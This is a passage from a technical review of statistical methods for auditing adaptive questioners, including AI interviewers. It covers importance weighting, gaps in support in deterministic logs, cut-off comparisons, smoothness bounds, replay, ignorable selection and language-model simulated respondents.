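The plain estimator counts missing answers as zero, so its result depends on how the auditor codes the answers. If supporters count as 1 and everyone else as 0, the plain estimate is 15% support. If they count as 0 and −1 instead, the estimate is −35%, which becomes 65% after adding 1 to return to the original scale. A baseline of 1 has the same effect. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that a fixed baseline leaves the expected estimate unchanged only if the expected weight is 1. An auditor can test an estimate by changing the baseline. If the estimate moves by more than chance would explain, either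 the support condition fails or the probabilities are wrong.

The self-normalised estimator assumes that people whose interviews are missing would answer like those whose interviews are in the log. A policy can therefore get a higher estimate by moving away from the data. Consider a target policy that uses F after every no, and after a yes uses F 1% of the time and G otherwise. The log covers only 0.5% of the interviews this policy would produce, all of them with people who said yes and got F. The self-normalised estimate is 70%, but the policy would record about 45%, because support would be close to 50% among people who said yes and 40% among those who said no. A developer who used the log to search for the policy with the highest estimate might choose this one.

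The effective sample size would again not reveal the problem. It is 500, because the 500 relevant interviews all have the same weight, 0.01. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends using this measure instead of the average weight, and rejecting an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the log. Here it is 50%, but the average weight is only 0.005. Auditors should check both, because they detect different problems.

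Clipping doesn't help either. It reduces the variance caused by large weights but doesn't remove the bias caused by missing support. In the "always G" example, the weights are all 0 or 1, so a cap of 3 would leave them unchanged. A strict cap, which discards every interview with a weight above it, can even create the same gap in a log that has full support. In the earlier log with random choices, a strict cap of 3 would remove all 100 people who said yes and got G. The plain estimate would then fall to 15% and the average weight to 0.5, as in the deterministic log.

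Doubly robust estimators are especially likely to give false confidence, because they protect against a poor response model only when there is support. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) shows that when support fails, the bias equals the model's error on the unsupported choices multiplied by how often the target policy makes them. Here the target policy makes an unsupported choice for half of all respondents, so a 20-point error in the model's prediction for them causes a 10-point error in the estimate.

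The log can't show which of the two models in the table is better. In one, support depends only on the wording, and in the other, only on the first answer. Both predict 70% support for people who said yes and got F, and 30% for people who said no and got G, so they fit every logged interview equally well. Their predictions differ only for combinations that never occurred. This estimate depends on one of those combinations, people who said yes and would get G, and both models are wrong about it by 20 points.

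## What can still be learned from a deterministic log?

Even if a questioner never chooses at random, similar people in its log may have been asked different questions. The developer may have changed the rules halfway through the survey, or the rules may use a score cut-off that separates nearly identical people. These differences can replace some of the missing randomness. Where there are none, an auditor can assume that answers don't change too abruptly from one kind of person to the next, or can try to answer a narrower question.

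### When the questioner changed versions

Suppose version 1 of the questioner in the running example uses wording F after a yes and G after a no, and version 2 does the reverse. Each version interviews 500 people, and the results match the true percentages:

| Version | Answer to question 1 | Wording | Interviews | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | F | 250 | 175 |
| 1 | No | G | 250 | 75 |
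| 2 | Yes | G | 250 | 125 |
| 2 | No | F | 250 | 100 |

Neither version always uses G, but together they used it for half of the people who said yes and half of those who said no. The auditor can treat the log as if a single questioner had tossed a coin and give every interview with G a weight of 2. The estimate is 2 × (125 + 75) out of 1,000, which is the correct 40%.

Langford and colleagues justify this by treating the choice of version as the action. Each version can react to the person in any way, as long as the choice of version doesn't depend on the person. Researchers can then use the log to evaluate any rule that picks one of the known versions for each person, even a rule that nobody has used.

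The auditor may not even need to know the versions. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, use the log to estimate how often each action followed each input over the whole period. They prove that the expected estimate is the same as if one random policy with those average probabilities had produced the log. In interview terms, their estimator is

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *Y* × *M* / max(π̂(*q* | *h*), τ)

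where *M* is 1 if the target policy would have asked the same question and 0 otherwise, π̂ is the estimated frequency, and τ is a floor that limits the weights, as clipping does. If yes answers count as 1 and no answers as 0, the floor can only lower the expected estimate when the frequencies are right. A low floor makes errors in the frequencies more serious. Mistaking a frequency of 6% for 5% inflates the estimate by a fifth.

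The proof requires the respondents in every period to come from the same population. If the same people went through both versions, version 1 would record 50% support and version 2 would record 45%. But if news raises support by 10 points under both wordings just before the changeover, version 2 records 55%, and the auditor concludes that it raises support when it actually lowers it. In the earlier example of changing opinion, the auditor could solve this problem by using each version's own probabilities, because each version chose partly at random. Here those probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the auditor has to pool the periods and assume that opinion stayed the same.

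Changes that show up in the recorded history are easier to handle. Suppose opinion is stable but 80% of version 2's respondents say yes to question 1, compared with 50% of version 1's. Weighting every interview with G by 2 gives an estimate of 55%, but the correct figure for the combined sample is 43%. The auditor can fix this by basing the weights on the actual frequency of G after each answer, which is 400 out of 650 after a yes and 250 out of 350 after a no. Such an adjustment doesn't help if people who give the same first answer in March and June would respond differently to the same follow-up.

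Running both versions at the same time keeps changes in opinion from skewing the comparison, but the developer still has to assign people to versions without regard to how they might answer. If version 2 runs only in a mobile app, its results describe app users. A developer may also decide when to replace a version based on the answers it was getting. Strehl and colleagues assume that the versions don't depend on the data used for the evaluation and leave the case where they do as an open problem, so their proof doesn't cover a questioner that keeps learning from its respondents.

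An auditor can partly check for changes over time by comparing answers to question 1, which both versions ask in the same way. If the developer later went back to version 1, a better check is to compare that version's two periods, which should give similar results if nothing changed over time. Neither check is conclusive, because opinion on the proposal could shift while answers to question 1 stay the same, or could shift during version 2 and shift back before version 1 resumed.

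In a longer interview, the target policy must also follow a single version after the two diverge. If the versions ask different second and third questions, no respondent was asked version 1's second question and then version 2's third.

### A random opening with fixed follow-ups

Some questioners make one random choice and then follow a fixed rule, as the AHEAD interviewers did with their bracket questions. Suppose an interviewer opens with a question about either hopes or worries, each with equal probability, and then asks about the proposal, using wording F after hopes and wording G after worries. Among 1,000 people on each route, 60% support the proposal after hopes and F, and 35% support it after worries and G.

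Each figure is a sound estimate of what that whole sequence would record, because people were assigned to it at random. The auditor can also use the log to evaluate a rule that picks the opening from background facts known in advance. For example, the rule might open with worries for people under 40 and hopes for everyone else. The auditor would keep only the people whose opening matches the rule and give each a weight of 2.

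The log can't show how people would answer wording G after the question about hopes. That combination never occurred, so the share expressing support could be anything from 0% to 100%. The 25-point gap between the two routes could come from the opening, the wording or both.

Langford and colleagues face the same problem with web pages that show several advertisements at once. They first treat each set of advertisements as a single action, so that only exact matches count, but most sets appear too rarely to evaluate. They therefore assume that the chance of a click is the advertisement's appeal on that page multiplied by a factor for its position. For example, suppose the factor for second place is half that for first place. If 3% of visitors click an advertisement in second place, 6% would click it in first.

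The equivalent assumption for interviews is that a question's position changes the answers by a fixed factor, whatever the earlier questions were about. This is hard to believe after the 1950 poll about reporters, where the usual explanation depends on what the earlier question asked. The no-direct-effect assumption is even stronger, because it implies that the opening makes no difference, so support after hopes and G would also be 35%.

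With random openings, the auditor can test that assumption if both routes later ask everyone an identical question, by comparing the answers as in the earlier experiments. The test fails if only people who gave certain earlier answers reach the shared question, because the two routes may then lead different kinds of people to it. A good result applies only to that question, and the opening might still affect answers to a later question about values.

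### People on either side of a cut-off

Some questioners turn earlier answers into a score that decides the next question. Suppose a survey scores people's enthusiasm from 0 to 100 and uses wording F for scores of 50 or above and wording G for lower scores. People who score 49.9 and 50.1 are nearly the same, so a jump in support at 50 is probably due to the wording. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

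Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend the idea to rules that use many inputs. They define an approximate propensity score, which in this setting is the average probability of wording F among points very close to a person's own inputs *x*:

*p*(*x*) = the limit, as δ shrinks to 0, of the average of π₀(F | *x*′) over all *x*′ within δ of *x*

This score is 1 well inside the region where the rule always uses F, 0 well inside the region where it always uses G, and one-half on a smooth border between them. Narita and Yata assume that people's average answers change continuously across the border, and prove that we can learn the effect of the choice from the log only where the score is strictly between 0 and 1.

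The auditor needs a working copy of the rule but doesn't have to work out where the border is. The method makes many slightly altered copies of each person's inputs and calculates the percentage for which the rule would choose F. With alterations of up to 5 points either way, a person who scores 52 would get F in 70% of the copies. The auditor keeps only the people whose copies include both wordings, then estimates the effect of the wording while adjusting for this percentage.

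Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, use the effect at the border to estimate the value of a target policy. With two wordings, the estimate is

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ [*Y* + β × (π(F | *h*) − π₀(F | *h*))]

where β is the estimated effect of using F instead of G. The formula starts from the recorded answers and adjusts them for everyone whose wording would change. It assumes that the effect is the same, on average, at every score.

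To see what happens if this assumption is wrong, suppose that scores are evenly spread and that support under G rises steadily from 20% at a score of 0 to 60% at 100. F adds nothing at a score of 0, but its effect grows steadily to 20 points at 100. The log then shows 47.5% support, and the effect at the cut-off is 10 points:

| Target policy | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| F from a score of 55 | 47.0% | 47.0% |
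| F from a score of 75 | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| Always G | 42.5% | 40.0% |

The estimate is accurate for a small move of the cut-off, because the people affected are close to it. It is less accurate for "always G", which also changes the wording for people with scores near 100. *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) warns that, without further assumptions, these comparisons show little about people far from the cut-off.

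Several cut-offs help only partly. If the cut-off is 50 in one country and 60 in another, people who score 55 get F in the first country and G in the second. To use this comparison, the auditor has to assume something about how the two countries would differ under the same wording. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) concludes that standard importance weighting can't evaluate new cut-offs for such rules, so the analyst has to extrapolate.

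Comparing only people near a cut-off can correct a misleading estimate, but the result can depend on how widely "near" is defined. The online marketplace Mercari offered coupons to customers whose predicted response was in the top 80%. Narita and colleagues compared customers near this cut-off and found that selection for a coupon raised spending by between 35% and 92% of the average, depending on the definition. Among all customers, those selected spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending, but that difference mixes the effect of the coupon with differences between the two groups of customers.

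The comparison used only 2,758 to 9,602 of the 89,486 customers. With the narrowest definition, the estimate of 35% had a standard error of 59 points, so it was compatible with no effect. Narita and colleagues also tested the method on simulated deterministic logs, where its typical error was about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a regression with the wrong form. Those simulations favoured the method because every action had the same average effect on everyone.

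The main obstacle in interviews is that many have no usable cut-off. In the running example, the next question depends on a yes-or-no answer, so no respondents fall just above or below a cut-off. A score that adds up five ratings from 1 to 5 isn't much better, because people one point apart differ by a whole step on at least one rating. The Mercari analysis held such discrete inputs fixed and varied only the continuous ones.

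AI interviewers may be more suitable, because a system that asks whichever question it predicts will be most informative has a border wherever two questions have equal predicted value. An auditor with the saved predictions could compare people for whom one question narrowly beat the other with people for whom it narrowly lost.

### Limits on how quickly answers change

For people far from any cut-off, an auditor can replace the assumption of a constant effect with a weaker one. Khan and colleagues assume that the average answer to a given question can't change by more than a constant *L* for each unit of distance between people. If *m*(*x*) is the average answer of people with inputs *x*, and *d* is the distance between two people's inputs, then

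the largest value of *m*(*x*′) − *L* *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *m*(*x*) ≤ the smallest value of *m*(*x*′) + *L* *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *x*′ covers everyone who could have got that question in the log. The auditor applies these limits to each person outside the log's support, keeps them within the range of possible answers, and averages them.

In the survey with enthusiasm scores, only people below 50 got wording G, and their support rises to 40% at the cut-off. If support can change by at most half a percentage point per score point, people who score 70 would have between 30% and 50% support under G. Averaging over all the missing scores and adding the people below 50 gives these ranges:

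| Largest change in support per score point | Range for "always G" |
|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 30.0% to 40.0% |
| 0.5 points | 28.8% to 41.3% |
| 1 point | 23.0% to 47.5% |
| No limit | 15.0% to 65.0% |

The last row is the worst-case range from the previous section. The other rows can settle the accusation of steering. The log recorded 47.5% support, so if the limit is below 1 point, the questioner must have raised support. Rejecting that conclusion requires believing that support under G rises at least 2.5 times as fast above the cut-off as below it.

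Khan and colleagues recommend starting with the conclusion that matters and working out how smooth the answers must be for it to hold, rather than choosing *L* in advance. In their example, a news site will adopt a policy only if at least 4.5% of users click, and it can be confident of reaching that rate if *L* is at most 0.5.

The log gives a minimum for *L* but no maximum. Here support under G rises by 0.4 points per score point among the people who got G, so an *L* below 0.4 would contradict the data. But if support rose by 0.8 points per score point above the cut-off, the true value of "always G" would be 45%, outside the first two ranges.

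Khan and colleagues tested their ranges on a yeast protein dataset that they turned into a decision problem with gaps in support. With *L* set at 3, the range contained the true value, to within one point, in 65% of trials with 1,000 records and 97% of trials with 10,000. Even the worst-case range did so in only 75% of the 1,000-record trials. These ranges cover uncertainty about the missing answers but not sampling error, and Khan and colleagues say that standard methods may not be able to add sampling error to the smoothness ranges.

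A second test used visits to Yahoo's front page, where Yahoo had shown each visitor a randomly chosen news article. The researchers removed records to imitate a site that showed some visitors only the more promising articles. They then evaluated policies that would have shown all the articles to more of those visitors. Between 4% and 17% of visits lacked support. With *L* set at 1, the ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case ranges.

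The method requires a meaningful distance between two people's histories. Khan and colleagues warn that categories are a problem, because the average answer may differ greatly from one category to the next. In the original running example, yes and no are one step apart, so when the auditor chooses *L*, they are guessing a range for the missing number, which is support for G among people who said yes. If *L* is 25 points, that support must be within 25 points of the 30% among people who said no. It is then between 5% and 55%, and the value of "always G" is between 17.5% and 42.5%.

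Free-text answers are no easier to work with. Software can convert each transcript into a list of numbers and measure the distances between lists, but most long transcripts will be far apart, which makes the ranges wide. Two transcripts can also be close by this measure yet differ in the one remark that would have changed the next answer.

Khan and colleagues also allow assumptions about order, which may be easier to defend. If people who said yes to question 1 would be at least as supportive under G as people who said no, the yes group's support under G would be at least 30%. The range for "always G" then narrows from 15–65% to 30–65%. This doesn't settle the accusation, because the 50% in the log is still inside the range.

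### Methods from rankings and auctions

Two recent methods evaluate deterministic systems by using randomness outside the system's choices. Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in users' clicks. A shopping site may always show the same ranked list to the same kind of user, but different users click on different items. The method weights each click by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. In one illustration, users click the third item 20% of the time in the log and would click it 48% of the time under the target policy, so each click on it gets a weight of 2.4.

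The method requires that any item users might click under the target policy also has some chance of being clicked under the logging policy. It also assumes that what happens after a click, such as a purchase, doesn't depend on the other items in the list. The main simulations had six items and six places, so every item always appeared and only the order changed. In a test on video recommendations, with ten items for six places and both policies deterministic, the method was still biased but more accurate than the older methods.

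Most interviews have no counterpart to these clicks because the questioner asks one question at a time, and a person who skips it can't choose to answer one that wasn't asked. The method might work for an interviewer that lets the person choose from a list of topics, such as rent, transport and schools. The auditor could then estimate the effect of reordering the list. But people who choose rent from the bottom of the list probably care more about it than people who would choose it only from the top, so giving the first group more weight could exaggerate concern about rent.

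Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Determinism*, find randomness in competitors. In the advertising auctions they study, the advertisement with the highest score always wins, but the best competing score varies from one auction to the next. They divide the scores into intervals and calculate, for each interval,

approximate selection probability = P(best rival score is in the interval) / P(best rival score is in or above the interval)

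The method uses this in place of the true selection probability, with a self-normalised estimator and a cap on the weights. In a two-week live test at the internet company NAVER, it correctly predicted 92.9% of the time whether a new system would get more clicks, compared with 78.6% for a simpler version. For daily predictions, that is 13 days out of 14 against 11, a difference of only two days. The two versions' errors were typically almost the same size.

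A questioner can also choose among candidate questions by score, but in most questioners all the scores depend on the same history, so the same question is chosen every time that history occurs. An auditor who estimated how often a given score wins across all histories could assign a positive probability to a question that the questioner would never ask after a particular history. This error is why fitted probabilities produced an estimate of 30% instead of 40% in the deterministic running example. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their model uses only the scores and ignores other features of the auction, and that other fields would need their own equivalent of the competing price.

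Quotas may also vary which question is asked of people with the same history. Suppose a survey stops asking a question once 500 people have answered it, and later respondents with the same history get the second-ranked question instead. The order in which people arrive then decides who gets which question. As with a change of version, the comparison fails if early and late respondents differ.

Rounding errors can also lead a language model that always picks its most likely token to ask different questions after the same history, by changing which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the respondent, this variation amounts to a small experiment. The auditor would have to rerun the model many times under realistic conditions to estimate how often each question comes up, and the results would apply only to near-ties.

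People's answers also contain some randomness. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from whatever is on their minds, two people with the same mixed feelings may give different first answers and get different follow-ups. However, nobody records the probability of each answer, and saying yes may change how a person answers the next question. An auditor who treated the first answer as random would usually mistake existing differences between people who answered differently for an effect of the follow-ups they got.

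### Choosing a question the log can answer

If none of these sources is good enough, the auditor can choose a target policy that the log supports. Strehl and colleagues prove that a log can be used to find a policy almost as good as the best well-supported one, but this method may miss a better policy with little support. Their guarantee weakens quickly as support decreases. With 10,000 interviews, ten candidate policies and exact probabilities, there is 95% confidence that the chosen policy is within 7 points of the best well-supported one if each question it needs came up at least half of the time. If the minimum is 10%, the margin is 35 points.

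An auditor can still answer narrower questions. In the deterministic running example, the log reliably shows that "always G" would record 30% support among people who said no to question 1, who make up half of the population. In a longer interview, the auditor could evaluate only the items that come before the target policy first departs from the logged questions. If two versions of a questioner differed in one follow-up out of ten, the auditor could estimate the effect of changing that follow-up without evaluating the other nine.

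The narrower question may leave out the disputed habit. If the developer never varied a loaded follow-up, every fully supported policy includes it, so an audit of those policies alone can't detect its effect. The auditor should therefore report the original target policy and its supported share along with the narrower result. Choosing the narrower target from the questioner's rules before looking at the answers also helps, because it keeps anyone from picking the comparison with the most convenient result.

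Even a fully supported question may need an impractically large log if the interview is long. In Jajoo's 24-step example, seven new sequences run under the target policy would be as informative as nearly 144,000 logged ones.

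## When can a model of the respondent stand in for randomisation?

If nobody in the log answered the question an auditor cares about, the auditor might be able to estimate the missing answers with a model of how people answer. Under the simplest model, the no-direct-effect assumption, asking one question does not change the answer a person would give to another. Each person then has one fixed answer to each question, so a logged answer is also what that person would have said on any other route that included the question.

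Medical researchers have developed this idea furthest, because doctors also choose each test based on earlier results. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient with chest pain. The doctor orders a blood test, sees the result, orders an invasive scan of the heart's arteries, and then decides whether the patient is having a heart attack. A hospital might want to use its old records to estimate how many diagnoses an AI system would get wrong if it chose the tests. The assumption here is that a test reveals the patient's condition without changing it. This is reasonable for the blood test but less so for the scan, which can cause bleeding or infection.

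Interview questions vary in the same way. Asking people their age probably has little effect on what they say later, but asking whether they are afraid of crime may change what they say about the police.

### Three ways to use the same records

Von Kleist and colleagues compare three approaches. The first, which they call offline reinforcement learning, is the importance weighting described earlier. It allows questions to affect later answers, but it can use a record only if the logging policy asked exactly what the target policy would have asked.

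The missing-data approach treats the log as a table with a column for every question and a blank wherever a question wasn't asked. The analyst either fills in the blanks with a statistical model or gives extra weight to the complete records. The target policy then runs on the completed table and receives an answer only when it asks the question. This approach needs the no-direct-effect assumption, and weighting also needs some complete records from every kind of person. However, it allows the questioner's choices to depend on some information that wasn't logged for that person. For example, a doctor may have acted on a test result that is missing from the patient's record, as long as the complete records include that test's results.

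Von Kleist and colleagues propose a third approach, semi-offline evaluation, which runs the target policy on each record as it stands and blocks any question whose answer is missing from it. A record can be used to replay any policy that would have asked that person the same questions or only some of them. The approach assumes that questions have no direct effects and that the questioner had no hidden inputs.

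Blocking alone would give a biased result, because the people with enough answers may differ from the rest. The method therefore weights the records. If the target policy is deterministic, a record that contains every answer it needs gets the weight

*w* = 1 / [π₀(at least *q*′₁ | *h*₁) × … × π₀(at least *q*′ₖ | *h*ₖ)]

and any other record gets zero. Here *q*′ₜ is whatever the target policy would ask at step *t*, which may be nothing, and each factor is the probability that the logging policy asked at least that much. The history *h*ₜ is the real one. It includes answers that the target policy would never have seen, because those answers may have affected what the logging policy asked next.

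Suppose a survey has ten optional questions and tosses a coin to decide whether to ask each one. An auditor wants to know how people would answer the tenth question under two target policies. This table shows how many of 1,000 interviews each kind of weighting could use, on average:

| Approach | Interviews it can use | Target asks only the tenth question | Target asks all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
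| Offline reinforcement learning | Those with exactly the same questions | About 1 | About 1 |
| Missing data | Those with all ten questions | About 1 | About 1 |
| Semi-offline | Those with at least the target's questions | 500 | About 1 |

The semi-offline approach is far better for the short questionnaire because it doesn't need answers to the other nine questions. It has no advantage for the long questionnaire because only complete records contain all ten answers.

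### Tests on artificial and medical data

Von Kleist and colleagues tested the approaches on artificial data, from which they hid some values so that they could compare each estimate with the truth. They ran five experiments:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| All assumptions held | All three kinds of weighting worked, and semi-offline weighting needed the least data for a policy that took each measurement half of the time |
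| Only 0.007% of records were complete | None could evaluate a policy that took every measurement |
| The log always included one measurement | Offline weighting failed for two policies that could skip it, but the other methods worked |
| The choice of measurements had hidden inputs | The weighted estimates stayed close to the truth, although theory doesn't guarantee this |
| Measurements changed the underlying values | Only offline weighting stayed close to the truth |

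The third experiment shows how the no-direct-effect assumption can help with a deterministic log. If a questioner always asks a particular question, offline weighting can't show what would happen without it, but replay can leave it out. In the last experiment, every method that relied on the assumption was badly biased when the assumption was false, and it may well be false for an interview log.

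Von Kleist and colleagues also cite a 50-fold gain in data efficiency from a study of HIV care, but that figure is the top of a range. Caniglia, Robins and Cain (2019), in *Emulating a trial of joint dynamic strategies*, used records of 41,724 people with HIV to compare four strategies for how often to test patients and when to switch their drugs. Few doctors had kept exactly to any of these strategies, and after five years between 45 and 164 patients were still following each one.

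Caniglia and colleagues then assumed that a blood test affects survival only through treatment decisions. This let them delete surplus test results and keep patients whose doctors had tested them too often. Between 24,901 and 30,334 patients now followed each strategy for the full five years, and many patients counted towards more than one strategy. The effective sample size for comparing survival rose by a factor of 7 to 53.

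Liu, Shahn and Robins (2019), in *Efficient estimation of optimal regimes under a no direct effect assumption*, derive estimators that get still more precision from the same assumption. These estimators are difficult to implement, and von Kleist and colleagues note that the developers had evaluated them only for a single test at a single point in time.

### What replay can do for an interview

Replay is most useful when the logging policy asked more questions than the target policy would. An auditor could use it to estimate what a shorter questionnaire would have recorded, or what an AI interviewer would have concluded about people if it had skipped one of its follow-up questions.

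Changing the order of questions also requires assuming that answers don't drift over time. In a companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings*, von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) analyse measurements that stay the same over time, so a policy can take them in any order. A person's date of birth is constant in this way, but their patience may decline over time even if no single question causes it.

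The 1950 poll about reporters shows how badly replay can fail. If a pollster had always asked about American reporters first, the log would show that 73% of people were willing to admit Communist reporters. Replaying the same records with the questions reversed would again give 73%, because replay treats each answer as fixed. When pollsters actually asked about Communist reporters first, 36% said yes.

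Replay also can't supply answers to a question that nobody in a group was asked. In the deterministic running example, the range for "always G" is still 15% to 65%, even if earlier questions have no effect.

Treating F and G as the same question would fill the gap, but it would also clear any questioner accused of using loaded wording.

### When the choice of questions can be ignored

Other response models allow people's answers to vary by chance and use each person's earlier answers to predict later ones. With such a model, an analyst may be able to ignore how the questioner chose its questions. Let θ stand for the unknown numbers in the response model, such as the difficulty of each question in a test. The likelihood is the probability of the logged interviews for a given θ. Apart from people's background facts, each interview contributes

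π₀(*q*₁ | *h*₁) × p(*a*₁ | *h*₁, *q*₁; θ) × … × π₀(*q*ₖ | *h*ₖ) × p(*a*ₖ | *h*ₖ, *q*ₖ; θ)

The selection probabilities don't depend on θ, so they multiply the likelihood by the same factor for every θ and don't change which θ fits best. Statisticians call such a selection process ignorable. This works even for a deterministic questioner, which selects each logged question with probability one.

Adaptive tests show how a model of the respondent can stand in for randomisation. Suppose half of all students are strong and half are weak, and earlier research has shown that strong students have six times the odds of weak students of answering any question correctly. A test starts with a medium question, which 80% of strong students and 40% of weak students get right. Only students who get it right then see a hard question.

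Among 1,000 students, 600 see the hard question, and 280 of them, or 47%, get it right. This overstates how well the whole class would do, because 400 of the 600 are strong. The model can correct for this, because the only success rates that fit both the 280 correct answers and the six-to-one odds are 60% for strong students and 20% for weak ones. At those rates, 40% of the whole class would get the question right.

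The analyst needed the right model in place of the selection probabilities. Suppose the hard question depends on a technique that no weak student knows. If 70% of strong students get it right, the log again shows 280 correct answers out of 600, but the true figure for the whole class is 35%. The analyst could not tell from this log that the six-to-one rule had failed.

The analysis must also include everything that influenced the choice of questions. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish between internal selection, which uses earlier answers on the test, and external selection, which uses separate information such as a student's level of education. A model of the test answers already includes the information used for internal selection, provided the analyst keeps the answers that determined which questions came next.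 In the example, an analyst who dropped the medium question and treated the 600 students as typical would get 47% again.

If the log contains only the words, the respondent's tone of voice would be external information available to the interviewer. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) also considers test-takers who skip questions or choose which ones to answer. These cases are harder than adaptive selection because the answer a person would have given may be their reason for skipping the question. For example, a respondent may avoid a question about debt because the debt is large.

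Ignorable selection can hold even when earlier questions directly affect later answers. The response model above can allow for these effects because it includes the whole history, but the log must contain information about them. In the deterministic running example, the likelihood does not contain *g*, the support for wording G among people who said yes, unless the model links *g* to something else.

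An analyst could use Bayesian statistics, which combines the likelihood with a prior describing how plausible each value was beforehand. If the prior makes every value of *g* equally plausible, the estimate for "always G" is 40%. This happens to be right, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 64%, and a million more interviews would hardly narrow it.

### The dispute over adaptive conjoint analysis

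Market researchers have argued about whether they can ignore how the questions were chosen. In conjoint analysis, they estimate how much people value each feature of a product by asking them to compare whole products. A widely used adaptive version asks how strongly the person prefers one of two products. It chooses pairs that the person should like about equally, judging by their earlier answers.

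Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that this rule biases the results. A simplified version of their argument involves a person who values a bag's handle at 20 points and its pocket at 30. The first question asks how much more the pocket is worth. The true answer is 10, but the person makes errors and is equally likely to answer 30 or −10. The software then asks for the value of whichever feature seems to be worth less, and the person answers correctly:

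| First answer | Next question is about | Estimated value of handle | Estimated value of pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Handle | 20 | 50 |
| −10 | Pocket | 40 | 30 |
| Average | | 30 | 40 |
| True value | | 20 | 30 |

Both averages are 10 points too high, which is a proportionally larger error for the handle. Always asking about the handle second would give the correct averages. The adaptive rule causes the bias because the error in the first answer determines what the software asks next. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

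Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people with identical tastes who each answered 20 comparisons. The estimated values were 11% to 18% too high, with the largest overestimates for the least valued features. When they kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared. This is strong evidence that the bias came from the link between the errors and the choice of questions.

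They also compared real customers' answers about laptop bags. On average, the estimated values were 42% larger for 80 people who got adaptive questions than for 88 who got fixed ones. But the gap varied erratically from feature to feature, and three of the ten estimates were smaller with adaptive questions. The winner's curse probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the bias in the simulations was much smaller. Chance differences between two small groups may have contributed. A route effect may have contributed too, because earlier researchers had suggested that people use the whole answer scale even when the two products are close.

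Pooling everyone's answers in a single analysis introduces a selection effect, because the software tends to ask people about features that they value less. When Hauser and Toubia pooled the answers about laptop bags, the adaptive estimates came out 53% lower than the fixed ones, instead of 42% higher. The direction of the error can therefore depend on how the analyst combines the interviews.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, based their reply on the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the relevant information in the data about the unknown values. The software chose its questions using recorded answers, so its selection probabilities drop out of the likelihood. An analyst who accepts the principle can therefore ignore the selection rule after the data are collected.

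Hauser and Toubia ask whether the estimates would be right on average if the same people took the survey many times, whereas Liu, Otter and Allenby ask what an analyst should conclude from the answers people actually gave. When errors are normally distributed, the maximum-likelihood estimates are the same least-squares estimates that Hauser and Toubia found to be biased, so selection can be ignorable even when the estimates are wrong on average.

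A Bayesian analysis adds a population model, which describes how people's values vary. If the population model and the response model are both right, overestimates for some people balance underestimates for others. In one simulation, Hauser and Toubia found that a Bayesian method that pulls individual estimates towards the population average gave averages that were too low. The likelihood argument applies to such a method only if the method includes the initial ratings that the software uses to choose pairs and its population model is right.

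Hauser and Toubia show that a standard analysis can give wrong results when the questions depend on earlier errors. Liu, Otter and Allenby show that a correct likelihood analysis doesn't need the selection rule. Neither result shows that people answer adaptive and fixed questions in the same way.

The dispute also affects how an auditor should interpret profiles of people's preferences. In the bag example, the adaptive questioner would record an average value of 30 for the handle, while a questioner that always asked about the handle second would record 20. Two systems can therefore produce different average profiles even if neither influences anybody's answers.

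### Can a language model play the respondent?

A language model can also serve as a response model by predicting from a transcript how the person would have answered a question they weren't asked. Unlike the model in the adaptive test, it can use free-text answers. It also has information from its training about how people talk and think. Some outside information is necessary when the questioning policy was deterministic, because the log alone can't determine how the person would have answered.

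*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* replaces importance weighting with a simulator, which ranked agents accurately across several kinds of task. The simulator is designed to keep its responses close to those in the log. This makes sense where the log has relevant examples, but it doesn't provide evidence where the log has none.

The agents in that work use environments such as shopping websites, where researchers can check a prediction by running the agent. An auditor can't check a prediction by interviewing the same person again, because the person will remember the first interview. To measure steering, the auditor also needs to know how large the difference between two policies is, so a correct ranking isn't enough.

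To check a simulator for this purpose, an auditor needs experiments in which real people got different questions at random. The simulator has to reproduce the differences between the groups as well as the overall averages. For example, one that always gave a median monthly spending of $1,200 would be close to the Consumer Expenditure Survey's $1,224. But it would miss the entire effect of the first figure in the AHEAD experiment. The human experiments described earlier suggest several tests:

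| Experiment with real people | Result to reproduce |
|---|---|
| First figure of $500 or $5,000 in AHEAD | Median spending of $895 or $1,455 |
| Order of the two questions about reporters | 36% or 73% willing to admit Communist reporters |
| Chatbot suggests a category for each answer (Barari and colleagues, 2025) | People confirm 92% to 96% of suggestions |
| Chatbot asks easy or hard questions first (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) | Hard questions make people easier to sway in some later choices, but not all |

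The two chatbot studies are the closest to an AI interview, and they can reveal opposite errors. A simulated respondent would fail the third test if it rarely agreed with the chatbot, and the fourth if it became easier to sway in every choice after a hard conversation. The simulated users in the study by Bose and colleagues accepted claims about preferences they had never stated, so agreeing too readily is a realistic concern.

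Published experiments are less reliable as tests because a language model may have read about them. The 1950 poll is a textbook example, and a model could reproduce its percentages from memory without being able to predict the effect of a new pair of questions. New or unpublished experiments are safer, especially if they use the same topics and kind of interviewer as the log.

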